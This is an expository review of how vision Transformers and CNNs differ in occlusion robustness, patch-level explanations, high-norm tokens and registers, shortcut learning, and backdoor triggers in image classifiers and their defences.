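Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared ViTs with ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M. For each layer, they calculated how strongly each input pixel affected the values at the centre of the grid. The region with a noticeable effect is the effective receptive field. It started small and grew gradually in the ResNets, while in the ViTs it was larger in the lower layers and covered much of the image about halfway through the network. Even then, the central token's own patch had a much stronger effect than the rest of the image, because the residual connections carry its content forward.

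Dosovitskiy and colleagues found both local and far-reaching heads in the lowest layers, but this mix depends on the amount of training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally. A ViT apparently learns local processing if it sees enough images. Two ViTs with the same architecture can therefore differ in how quickly they mix information across the image. Finding out which pixels could have influenced an early token requires measuring this on the specific model.

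Raghu and colleagues also tested whether tokens keep their location, using centred kernel alignment, a measure of whether the same pairs of images are similar in two sets of vectors. In ViTs with a class token, a patch token in the last layer was most similar to the image patch at its own position, although tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. Positions in a ResNet's last grid were much less distinct. However, a ViT that averaged its patch tokens instead of using a class token also lost much of its localization. In that model, a classifier trained on a single token from the last layer did about as well as one trained on all the tokens, so every position held roughly the same summary of the image.

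A token's position in the last layer therefore indicates a location in the image more reliably when the model has a class token. This result is an average over thousands of images, so a few tokens per image could behave quite differently without changing it much. Later work, described below, found such tokens.

In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the blocks in the first half of the network changed the patch tokens considerably but added relatively little to the class token. The blocks in the second half did the reverse. A picture of what the class token attends to in an early layer therefore probably reveals little about the decision.

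### Recognizing objects with patches missing

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen patches in the ImageNet validation images and measured classification accuracy. With half of the patches missing, DeiT-S reached 70%, while a ResNet-50 of about the same size fell to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the patches missing, which left only about 20 of 196. Removing half of the patches also changed DeiT-B's final class token less than the ResNet's final features. Their correlations with the values for the intact image were 0.77 and 0.13, respectively.

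Two features of this test favoured the Transformers. DeiT's training recipe erases random parts of the training images, so the model had already been trained on images with missing areas. The black squares also lined up with the ViT's patch grid, so each one altered exactly one input token. A CNN's filters slide across the squares' borders and respond to edges that are not part of the scene.

Training affects how well a model handles missing patches. In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022), hiding patches during pretraining or augmentation made both a ViT-S and a ResNet-50 significantly more robust to missing patches. A fairer test of architecture therefore needs a modern CNN. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) compared ConvNeXt and Swin models with similar size, computation and ImageNet accuracy. When patches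 were replaced with patches from other images, ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin. This test is harder than blacking patches out because the inserted patches may contain evidence for a wrong class. After training on images with such mixed patches, ConvNeXt did as well on this test as the ordinary Swin. Swin itself gained little from the same training.

The results were less uniform on more natural occlusion. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, a prediction counts as correct if the right class was among the model's top five.

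| Occlusion | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, mixed patches | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out objects pasted over ImageNet images | 47.6 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| Simulated scenes | 25.4 | 26.1 | 18.4 |
| Photographs with a block or card in front | 40.4 | 42.6 | 41.9 |

Swin did much better than ConvNeXt on pasted objects, but ConvNeXt did better in the simulated scenes. In real photographs, the two tiny models scored almost the same, while the next larger ConvNeXt scored 48.4%, compared with 44.3% for the corresponding Swin.

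Transformers seem to have the clearest advantage when small obstacles are scattered over the object. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested models on 23 classes of objects cropped from real videos. ViTs were more accurate than CNNs on the occluded images, and newer CNNs were more accurate than older ones. The CNNs had particular trouble with objects seen through fences or leaves. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found the same pattern in models pretrained on captioned images. The Transformers and CNNs had similar accuracy on fully visible vehicles, but the Transformers did much better under dispersed occlusion. Training methods also made a substantial difference.

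Claims that Transformers are more robust in general have held up less well. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with almost identical accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. When the CNN was trained with the Transformer's recipe, the two resisted deliberate attacks about equally well. The Transformer remained better on images unlike the training data, which the paper attributed to self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) borrowed a few design elements from Transformers and built CNNs without attention that matched or beat Transformers on such images. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found that neither ConvNeXt nor Transformers were clearly more robust, and that both relied too much on texture and background.

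Someone inspecting a Transformer's decision by hiding patches can therefore overlook a patch that the model was using, because the prediction can survive without it. If a DeiT still recognizes a dog with half of the image hidden, hiding only the dog's nose may not change the prediction, even though the nose contributed to the original score. With an older CNN, a patch is more likely to seem important when it isn't, because the black square used to hide it may itself make the prediction collapse.

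### Which patches are enough

Random removal shows how much a model can lose, but not which patches would have been enough. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched for these directly. They divided each image into 7 by 7 squares and looked for the smallest sets of squares that nearly preserve the prediction when the rest of the image is blurred. Let f(I) be the probability of the predicted class for the full image and f(N) the probability when only the squares in N are sharp. N is a minimal sufficient explanation if

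- f(N) ≥ 0.9 f(I), and
- f(n) < 0.9 f(I) for every smaller set n contained in N.

The 49 squares can form about 560 trillion sets, so the group used a beam search that kept only the five most promising combinations at each step. An image usually has several minimal sets, and the search can miss some of them.

The second step removes each square in turn from a minimal set, then a second square from each of the reduced sets, and so on. It stops along any branch where the probability falls below half of f(I). The reduced sets that stay above this threshold are called sub-explanations. Suppose a minimal set for a cat consists of an ear, an eye and a paw. If hiding the paw lowers the probability only from 92% to 75% of its original value, and hiding the ear has a similar effect, the model adds up evidence from several parts. Jiang, Khorram and Li call this compositional behaviour, and it produces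 many sub-explanations. If hiding the paw lowers the value to 20%, the model depends on that combination, though it may still recognize the cat from another, such as the tail and the whiskers. This behaviour is called disjunctive because one set or another is enough, and it produces few sub-explanations.

The group ran this search on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows averages per image for seven of the models.

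| Model | Minimal sets | Squares per set | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from a CNN | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256, distilled from a CNN | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

The ordinary Transformers are compositional, while the ResNets and the distilled Transformers are disjunctive. ConvNeXt has almost as many sub-explanations as Swin despite having no attention. Distilling DeiT-S from a CNN cut its number of sub-explanations by about 80%, even though its layers stayed the same apart from an extra token. Grouping the models simply as Transformers or CNNs would therefore misplace both ConvNeXt and the distilled DeiT-S.

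The number and size of the minimal sets are less consistent. ConvNeXt has many small sets, like the newer ResNets, and the original ResNet-50 has fewer sets than any of the Transformers. Set size also affects the last column, because a set of eight squares contains 254 smaller sets and a set of six contains 62. But set size cannot explain the result for ConvNeXt, whose sets are about as small as those of the newer ResNet.

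To find the cause, Jiang, Khorram and Li changed ConvNeXt and Swin step by step. Smaller filters reduced ConvNeXt's sub-explanations from 5,360 to 3,090, and smaller attention windows reduced Swin's from 7,268 to 4,276. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization then lowered them to 673 and 943. Batch normalization, which ResNets use, rescales each channel separately with statistics from many images, whereas layer normalization rescales all channels of a token together. Group normalization, which also works across channels, raised the counts to more than 7,000 in both models. The researchers suggest that batch normalization allows a few strongly active channels to dominate the prediction, and they found larger peaks in the last block of the batch-normalized models. But normalization is not the only cause, since the distilled DeiT-S kept its layer normalization.

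The differences persisted when the group retrained several models from three random starting points, but their size depends heavily on how the hidden squares are filled. With plain grey instead of a blur, Swin's sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt's from 5,360 to 769, while the original ResNet-50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin and ConvNeXt still had the most, but ConvNeXt's lead over the ResNet shrank from 18-fold to about threefold. With grey filling, Swin also needed fewer squares per set than the ResNet, the reverse of the result with blur. The claim that some models build on many partial contributions is therefore better supported than any particular ratio between models.

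For a disjunctive model, an explanation map that highlights one sufficient set of squares may omit several others, and the model may make the same prediction without the highlighted squares. For a compositional model, the brightest patch may be only one of many that each add a little. A model's normalization and whether it had a CNN teacher are better clues to which case applies than whether it is a Transformer. They are only clues because the models often behave alike on individual images, and even the ordinary Transformers could classify about 10% of the images from two squares.

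Jiang, Khorram and Li also tested whether the models rely on the same parts of an image. They computed a heat map on one model, then revealed the highlighted pixels step by step to another and recorded its confidence relative to its confidence on the full image. Regions chosen with VGG19, an older CNN, gave ConvNeXt-T an average score of 0.82, but regions chosen with ConvNeXt-T gave VGG19 only 0.65. ConvNeXt models formed a separate group in this test from both the Transformers and the ResNets. An explanation computed on one model is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation of another, even if their accuracy is similar.

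### Background patches that store information about the whole image

All of these tests change the input. Another approach is to read the tokens inside a ViT, but some of them no longer describe their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in the attention maps of several ViTs, often on empty background. In DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model, these spots coincided with "high-norm" tokens, whose vectors had a length, or norm, about ten times the normal value. These tokens made up 2.37% of the patch tokens, first stood out around layer 15 of 40, and appeared mostly where a patch looked very similar to its neighbours.

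Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to compare what normal and high-norm tokens contain. The models identified a patch's position in 41.7% of cases from a normal token but in only 22.8% from a high-norm token, and they reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one high-norm token reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one normal token. The researchers concluded that the vision transformer recognizes patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the entire image.

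*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a later reproduction, tested how general this is. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of its linear classifiers, each trained on one token per image. High-norm tokens are the 2% of each model's tokens with the largest norms. Swin and PVT have no class token, so the last column gives their accuracy using the average of all tokens.

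| Model | Normal token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT-III-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| PVT v2-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

The effect also appears in models much smaller than DINOv2-g, including the supervised DeiT-III-M. DINOv2-S has no distinct group of long tokens, and its longest tokens are hardly different from the rest. The two hierarchical models do not fit the pattern well, and in PVT the longest tokens are worse for classification.

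Baxevanakis and colleagues also caution that a bright spot in an attention map need not be a high-norm token. In DINOv2-L, they found bright spots without matching high-norm tokens in the output. The choice of layer may explain this, since Ma and colleagues report that norms drop sharply in that model's last block and measured them one block earlier. Anyone using norms to find these tokens should check more than the final layer.

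### Moving the tokens

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that the location of a high-norm token can be arbitrary. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, high-norm tokens appeared after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its units were consistently very active at those positions. The researchers identified such units in the layers up to that point, copied each unit's highest activation to a patch they chose, and set the unit to zero everywhere else. A high-norm token then appeared at the chosen patch, and the class token attended strongly to it. By choosing several patches, they could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

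The model needs this information. When the group switched the units off without providing another place for the long vectors, the model's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. A bright background patch can therefore matter a great deal to the computation even though the pixels underneath contribute almost nothing.

The blocking experiment by Ma and colleagues showed that information flows from the class token back into such patches. They also offer a mathematical explanation. They consider a simplified Transformer with only attention and residual connections, in which the class token keeps its direction. If every patch puts at least a share ε of its attention on the class token, the largest difference between a patch token and the class token, relative to the class token's length, shrinks in each layer to at most 1 − ε/2 times its previous value. With ε = 0.2, seven layers would more than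 halve it. The proof does not explain why only certain patches are affected or why their vectors grow. The MLP units that Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found could account for the growth, so the two explanations are compatible.

One recent result seems to contradict the idea of global storage. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, found that long tokens mostly carried texture and background. Removing the five most active features from these tokens reduced the similarity of the model's representations by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers. But they studied layer 8 of DINOv2-S, a model in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found true high-norm tokens. They selected the longest 2.37% of its tokens instead, so their result is weak evidence about larger models. The large effect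 for registers is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active features reduced similarity by almost as much, 47.05%.

### What registers fix

Registers, the extra learned tokens that ViT-5 also uses, give the model another place to store this information. Darcet and colleagues added four registers during training and discarded them at the output. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, while ImageNet accuracy changed by at most half a point. On one dataset, a method that locates objects from patch features without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III. It became slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

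Jiang, Dravid and colleagues achieved much the same result without retraining by appending an empty token to a trained model and moving the long vectors there. DINOv2-L kept its ImageNet accuracy of 86.3%, and its attention maps became about as clean as those of a model trained with registers. This is useful for inspecting models trained without registers, although the resulting maps describe the edited model rather than the original.

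Class information can lie outside the object even when a model's maps are clean. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found the patch whose final token was most similar to the class token and checked whether it was inside the box annotators drew around the object. For a ResNet, they used the average of all positions in place of the class token. The patch was inside the box in 68.4% of images for the ResNet, 42.7% for the ViT and 41.5% for a ViT with registers. A ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 trained with identical settings differed in the same way from the start of training.

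Global attention appears to be one cause. When the group restricted attention in every layer of a ViT-Small to windows of 4 by 4 patches, the share rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The comparison with ResNets may favour them, because a ResNet's average is made of the same vectors it is compared with. One of the ViT-Base models in these experiments reached only about 62% accuracy, far below a well-trained DeiT-B, so the figures may not carry over to stronger models.

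Shi and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 without comparing it to a ResNet. They masked the image patches whose tokens were most similar to the model's class token. Masking more than half of the image this way did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly, while masking the least similar patches cut accuracy by up to 60%. In this model, the tokens most similar to the class token were mostly in places the prediction did not need.

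## Faults that test accuracy does not reveal

Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell sheep from goats. In its photographs, 95% of the sheep stand on grass and 95% of the goats stand on bare rock. It sets aside 1,000 of these photographs, 500 of each animal, as a test set. The table compares a classifier that responds only to the ground with one that responds only to the animal and is right 93% of the time on any background.

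| Group | Test images | Ground classifier | Animal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep on grass | 475 | 100% | 93% |
| Sheep on rock | 25 | 0% | 93% |
| Goats on rock | 475 | 100% | 93% |
| Goats on grass | 25 | 0% | 93% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 93% |

The company would choose the ground classifier based on test accuracy. In a barn with a concrete floor, where the cue is absent, that classifier could only guess. On a farm where the sheep graze among rocks, it would classify nearly all of them as goats. A larger test set from the same source would not help, because it would contain the same mixture. Overall accuracy is Σ_g p_g A_g, where p_g is the share of images in group g and A_g is the accuracy in that group. The two failing groups make up only 5% of the images, so errors on them can lower overall accuracy by at most five percentage points.

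The lowest A_g, here 0%, is called the worst-group accuracy. It exposes the fault, but to calculate it someone must already suspect that the ground affects the predictions and sort the images by ground. Finding out which patches drove the predictions can raise that suspicion.

The ground in this example is a shortcut. Testing can completely miss two other faults, because ordinary test images don't contain the patterns that cause them. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes a tampered model predict a class an attacker chose. An adversarial patch is a small pattern, often printed and placed in the scene, that causes errors in a model nobody has tampered with.

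### Shortcuts and the worst-off group

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for measuring shortcuts. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned ViTs and ResNets on this dataset. The ResNets came from the BiT family, and the table pairs them with ViTs pretrained on the same data.

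| Pretraining data | Model | Weights | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 96.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50x1 | 24 million | 92.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50x3 | 211 million | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S/16 | 22 million | 84.5% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50x1 | 24 million | 86.3% | 63.5% |
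| ImageNet | DeiT-B/16 | 86 million | 85.9% | 44.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50x3 | 211 million | 87.0% | 60.3% |

The ViTs did better than the ResNets in the worst group when pretrained on the larger dataset, but much worse when pretrained on the smaller one. DeiT-B and the large ResNet differ by about one point in average accuracy but by almost 16 points in the worst group, so neither architecture is safer in general. The training recipes also differed, since the ViTs and DeiTs used different augmentations as well as different data.

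To confirm that the background caused the errors, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each bird onto both kinds of background, producing 11,788 pairs. When ViT-B/16 classified a bird correctly, its prediction stayed the same on the other background 93.9% of the time, compared with 71.9% for DeiT-B. Only the background differed within a pair, so the changed predictions are direct evidence that the models used it as a shortcut.

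Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. Most of the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had 100% training accuracy even on their worst group. For ViT-S/16, average test accuracy stopped improving after about 30 passes through the training data, while accuracy on the birds with unusual backgrounds kept rising until about 50. A developer who stopped training when the average levelled off would miss the later improvement on these birds.

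Ghosal and colleagues attribute part of the ViTs' robustness to global attention, because worst-group accuracy fell steadily as they restricted how far patches could attend. But they applied this restriction only at test time, to a model trained with unlimited attention, so accuracy may have fallen simply because the model was not trained with the restriction.

### Cues that nobody labelled

A classifier can also learn a shortcut like the one in the sheep-and-goats example from a cue that no person looking through the photographs would notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied one such cue, the traces that JPEG compression leaves in pixel values. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and trained ResNet-50s on versions of the dataset in which a growing share of images were compressed with their class's setting. As the share grew,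 accuracy rose on test images processed in the same way. On the original test images, accuracy held steady at first and then fell clearly.

Standard datasets contain weak links of this kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and compression setting was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models pretrained on ImageNet-21k were all more sensitive to compression than their counterparts pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on the larger dataset, which made ViTs less dependent on backgrounds in the Waterbirds experiment, thus seems to make models more dependent on compression traces. These traces cover the whole image, so a map of important patches would probably not reveal them.

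Comparing the influential patches with the position of the object can help reveal shortcuts that have a location in the image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) removes one token at a time from a ViT-B/16 and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. It then divides the largest effect outside the annotated box around the object by the largest effect inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

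A comparison of three training methods used 26,317 ImageNet images that all three models classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for ordinary supervised training, 0.68 for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches, and 0.35 for DINO, a self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2. All three models have the same architecture, so the training method alone changed how much they depended on the surroundings.

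Some of the highest ratios revealed real shortcuts, including watermarks and the people in sports photographs. Others came from faulty annotations, such as a box in the rapeseed class that covered only a few plants in a field full of them. Ping-pong balls had average ratios between 3.2 and 4.8, partly because the ball often fills only one patch. A high ratio is therefore a reason to inspect an image, but it does not prove that the model used a shortcut. Kang and colleagues did not test their measure on shortcuts known in advance.

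An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on a particular attribute, such as the background or the patient's sex, can make more specific comparisons. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam et al., 2026) compares attribution maps from three models: the model under audit, a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, and a reference model trained on data balanced for that attribute. The method flags an area if the first two maps still agree there after it corrects for everything the reference map explains. It then groups images with similar flagged areas.

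Across five datasets, three of them medical, this method produced several distinct patterns within a single dataset, for both ResNets and ViTs. Averaging the maps over the whole dataset would have blended these patterns. Error rates also differed between groups, so an auditor could start with the group with the highest error rate. The method requires two additional models and a label for the suspected attribute on every image used to train them.

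### Wrong evidence in medical images

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned three ViTs to classify breast masses on mammograms. The models came close to the best published accuracy on the dataset, but for some images the most influential tokens lay outside the breast, for instance in fatty tissue of the chest. Removing these tokens changed the model's confidence, so the prediction depended on them. However, the researchers presented only selected examples, did not report how many patients were affected, and did not try to repair the models.

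A second case shows how easily a model's attention to a feature can be mistaken for reliance on it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 on 200 chest X-rays. On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, one head in the eighth layer put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of that text, while an even spread would give each patch about 0.5%. In 123 of the 200 images, this head attended at least twice as strongly to the corner as to the centre.

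To find out why the head attended to the corner, they painted over it with realistic tissue texture. Attention to the corner fell in 158 images. In the 123 affected images, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, and in the others it hardly changed. The corner's content clearly influences this head. But the model had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, not X-rays, so the head's attention to the corner cannot have come from learning that a hospital's label predicts disease.

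Strong attention to the text need not affect the diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in a ViT trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the prediction changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspicious heads changed it in 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information, but the results would fit equally well if the model hardly used the text. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test. Their erasure experiment measured only attention.

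CNNs also use shortcuts when classifying medical images. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the layers of a frozen ResNet-50. The final classifiers were good at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, but their confidence matched the actual frequency of disease poorly, which the ranking score alone would not have shown.

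### Repairing a shortcut

The most direct repair is to add images that break the correlation, such as sheep on rock. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much such images matter by removing 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, which left about six. A ResNet's performance fell to nearly random. A ViT of similar size also declined, but more slowly.

Collecting enough unusual images to retrain a large model can be expensive. A cheaper option is to freeze the encoder and retrain only the last layer on a small balanced set, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022. The sheep-and-goats example shows why this can work. Suppose the encoder provides two numbers. The animal signal a is +1 for a sheep and −1 for a goat, and is right 93% of the time. The ground signal g is +1 for grass and −1 for rock, and matches the label 95% of the time. If the two signals err independently,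 the best last layer computes the following score and predicts "sheep" when it is positive:

score = a ln(0.93/0.07) + g ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.59a + 2.94g

For a sheep on rock, a = +1 and g = −1, so the score is −0.35 and the model predicts "goat". In a balanced set, the ground matches the label only half the time, so its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, the score rises to 2.59 and the prediction is correct. This repair leaves the encoder unchanged, so it works only because the encoder already provided a usable animal signal. It would fail if training had left only the ground signal.

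Ordinary fine-tuning does not help if the new data contain the old correlation. Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned all layers of their ViT on chest X-rays, and the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 affected images.

Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring images, changing their colours and converting them to grey during training together made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to compression traces. They also repaired models that were already trained, including ViTs, by adding one linear layer trained to make the compression setting hard to predict from the output. Training against JPEG traces also changed sensitivity to other processing and camera settings, so a developer may not need to know every trace in advance.

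In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found and repaired faults in a VGG16, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. In skin images, plasters often appear next to harmless lesions and rulers next to malignant ones. The researchers clustered images by the features that contributed to the prediction and had people inspect the unusual clusters. For the ResNet-50, clustering the heat maps revealed a dark circle left by the microscope, which is always in the same place. This method missed the rulers, which appear in many positions, but clustering the features of an inner layer revealed them.

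To confirm a shortcut, the researchers inserted the artefact into test images of every class and measured accuracy again. They then either fine-tuned the model with a penalty for using the artefact or removed the corresponding direction from its internal features. Both approaches helped, but neither fully solved the problem. After one editing method that acts only on images with the artefact, the ResNet-50 had 87% accuracy on clean skin images and 60% on images with an inserted microscope circle. The gap was much smaller for a timestamp in endoscopy images, with 97% accuracy on clean images and 92% on images with the timestamp.

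### Covering a planted trigger

A model can be trained to misclassify images that contain a planted trigger, yet classify normal images about as accurately as a clean model. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) reports that a tampered ViT-Base was 79.04% accurate on normal ImageNet images, compared with 79.09% for a clean one. But when the researchers pasted the trigger onto images from a chosen class, the tampered model assigned 61.4% of them to the attacker's class. Inspecting the training data would have done little to reveal the attack, because the manipulated images made up about 0.05% of the dataset, had correct labels and did not visibly contain the trigger.

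The trigger was a square of 30 by 30 pixels, or 1.8% of the image. Subramanya and colleagues reasoned that if this square determines the prediction, an explanation of the prediction should highlight it. Their defence has three steps:

1. Classify the image and compute a heat map for the predicted class.
2. Place a black square of 30 by 30 pixels over the highest point of the map.
3. Classify the image again and use the new prediction.

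The table shows averages over ten pairs of classes. Trigger success is the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class. Overlap is the area shared by the cover and the trigger, divided by the area they occupy together.

| Model | Trigger success, before → after | Accuracy on normal images, before → after | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% | 0.19 |
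| ResNet-18 | 41.8% → 42.6% | 66.7% → 55.4% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% | 0.04 |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.3% → 76.0% | 0.27 |
| CaiT | 83.9% → 31.0% | 85.3% → 74.2% | 0.66 |

If two squares are the same size, an overlap of 0.47 means that the cover hides about 64% of the trigger. With ResNet-50's overlap, it hides about 8%, so the defence had little chance of working on that model. The slight rise in trigger success on ResNet-50 is not meaningful, because it amounts to 12 of the 500 images in the ten pairs (ImageNet has 50 validation images per class). On ViT-Base, trigger success fell for every pair, in one case from 84% to 6%.

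Covering the trigger also often restored the right answer. The defence raised ViT-Base's accuracy on images with a trigger from 21.4% to 66%, and CaiT's from 5.8% to 56.8%.

The defence lowers accuracy on normal images, where the cover hides a useful part of the object. Accuracy fell by about two points for ViT-Base but by 11 for CaiT, as much as for the CNNs. When Subramanya and colleagues also covered highlighted areas during training, ViT-Base recovered some of this accuracy. With the defence, its accuracy on normal images of the classes under attack rose from 73.2% to 76.4%, and trigger success fell further, to 12.6%. The defence doubles computing time because every image needs two passes through the model.

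The experiment supports only limited conclusions about Transformers and CNNs, partly because the cover was exactly the size of the trigger, a size that a defender would not normally know. Covers between 10 and 70 pixels wide still worked better than no cover in almost all cases, but 30 pixels worked best.

The explanation methods also differed between the two kinds of model. The ViT maps came from gradient-weighted rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, and the CNN maps mainly from Grad-CAM, which uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Subramanya and colleagues tried two more methods on ResNet-18 without success and concluded that the architecture was responsible, but they did not test any method on both kinds of model. Their defence also worked on PatchConv, which they count as a Transformer but which is a convolutional network that uses attention only to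 combine its final features. Convolution by itself therefore does not seem to prevent an explanation from locating a trigger.

Only the last layer was trained on the manipulated data, while the encoder stayed frozen, so the results may not apply to a model whose attention layers have been altered. Once someone suspects the fault, retraining the last layer on trusted images would be enough to repair it here, since models trained on clean data had a trigger success of 0%. A trigger inside a downloaded encoder is more serious because it can survive later fine-tuning.

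### Later tests of the finding

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, compared ViTs and CNNs without using any explanation method. They fine-tuned the models on manipulated data and then hid random patches of the test images. On two of three datasets, a ViT's accuracy on normal images dropped only slightly even with almost half the image hidden, while small local triggers succeeded much less often. CNNs lost more accuracy, and the triggers remained more effective, so the difference between the architectures does not come only from the choice of heat map.

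Hiding patches showed no consistent difference between ViTs and CNNs when triggers were spread faintly across the whole image. Shuffling the patches was a better test for ViTs. It greatly reduced accuracy on normal images while most triggers kept working, so a prediction that stays the same after shuffling is suspicious.

More recent work tests only ViTs. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar the attention heads' maps are. Heads usually attend to different parts of a normal image, but nearly all of them attend to a conspicuous local trigger. The detector takes the class token's attention map from every head, averages the similarity between pairs of maps within each layer, and uses the highest layer average as the image's score. It flags the image if this score is more than three standard deviations above the mean for 128 normal images. A second score measures whether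 some heads in a layer focus much more narrowly than others.

The next table shows the share of triggered images each test caught, then the share of normal images it wrongly flagged. The hidden-patch test is Doan and colleagues' method, as rerun by Huang and colleagues.

| Trigger | Hidden-patch test | Agreement between heads | Both DetectViT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (BadViT) | 91% / 18% | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 1.6% |
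| Local, encoder unchanged (TrojViT) | 88% / 21% | 90% / 4.2% | 91% / 5.9% |
| Local (BadCLIP) | 87% / 27% | 100% / 0.02% | 100% / 0.2% |
| Faint, whole image (BadVision) | not applicable | 0% / 0% | 96% / 3.0% |

False alarms matter because triggers are rare. If 50 of 1,000 images contain the first kind of trigger, the hidden-patch test catches about 45 of them but also flags 175 normal images, so about four out of five alarms are false. Using both DetectViT scores catches 50 and flags 15 normal images.

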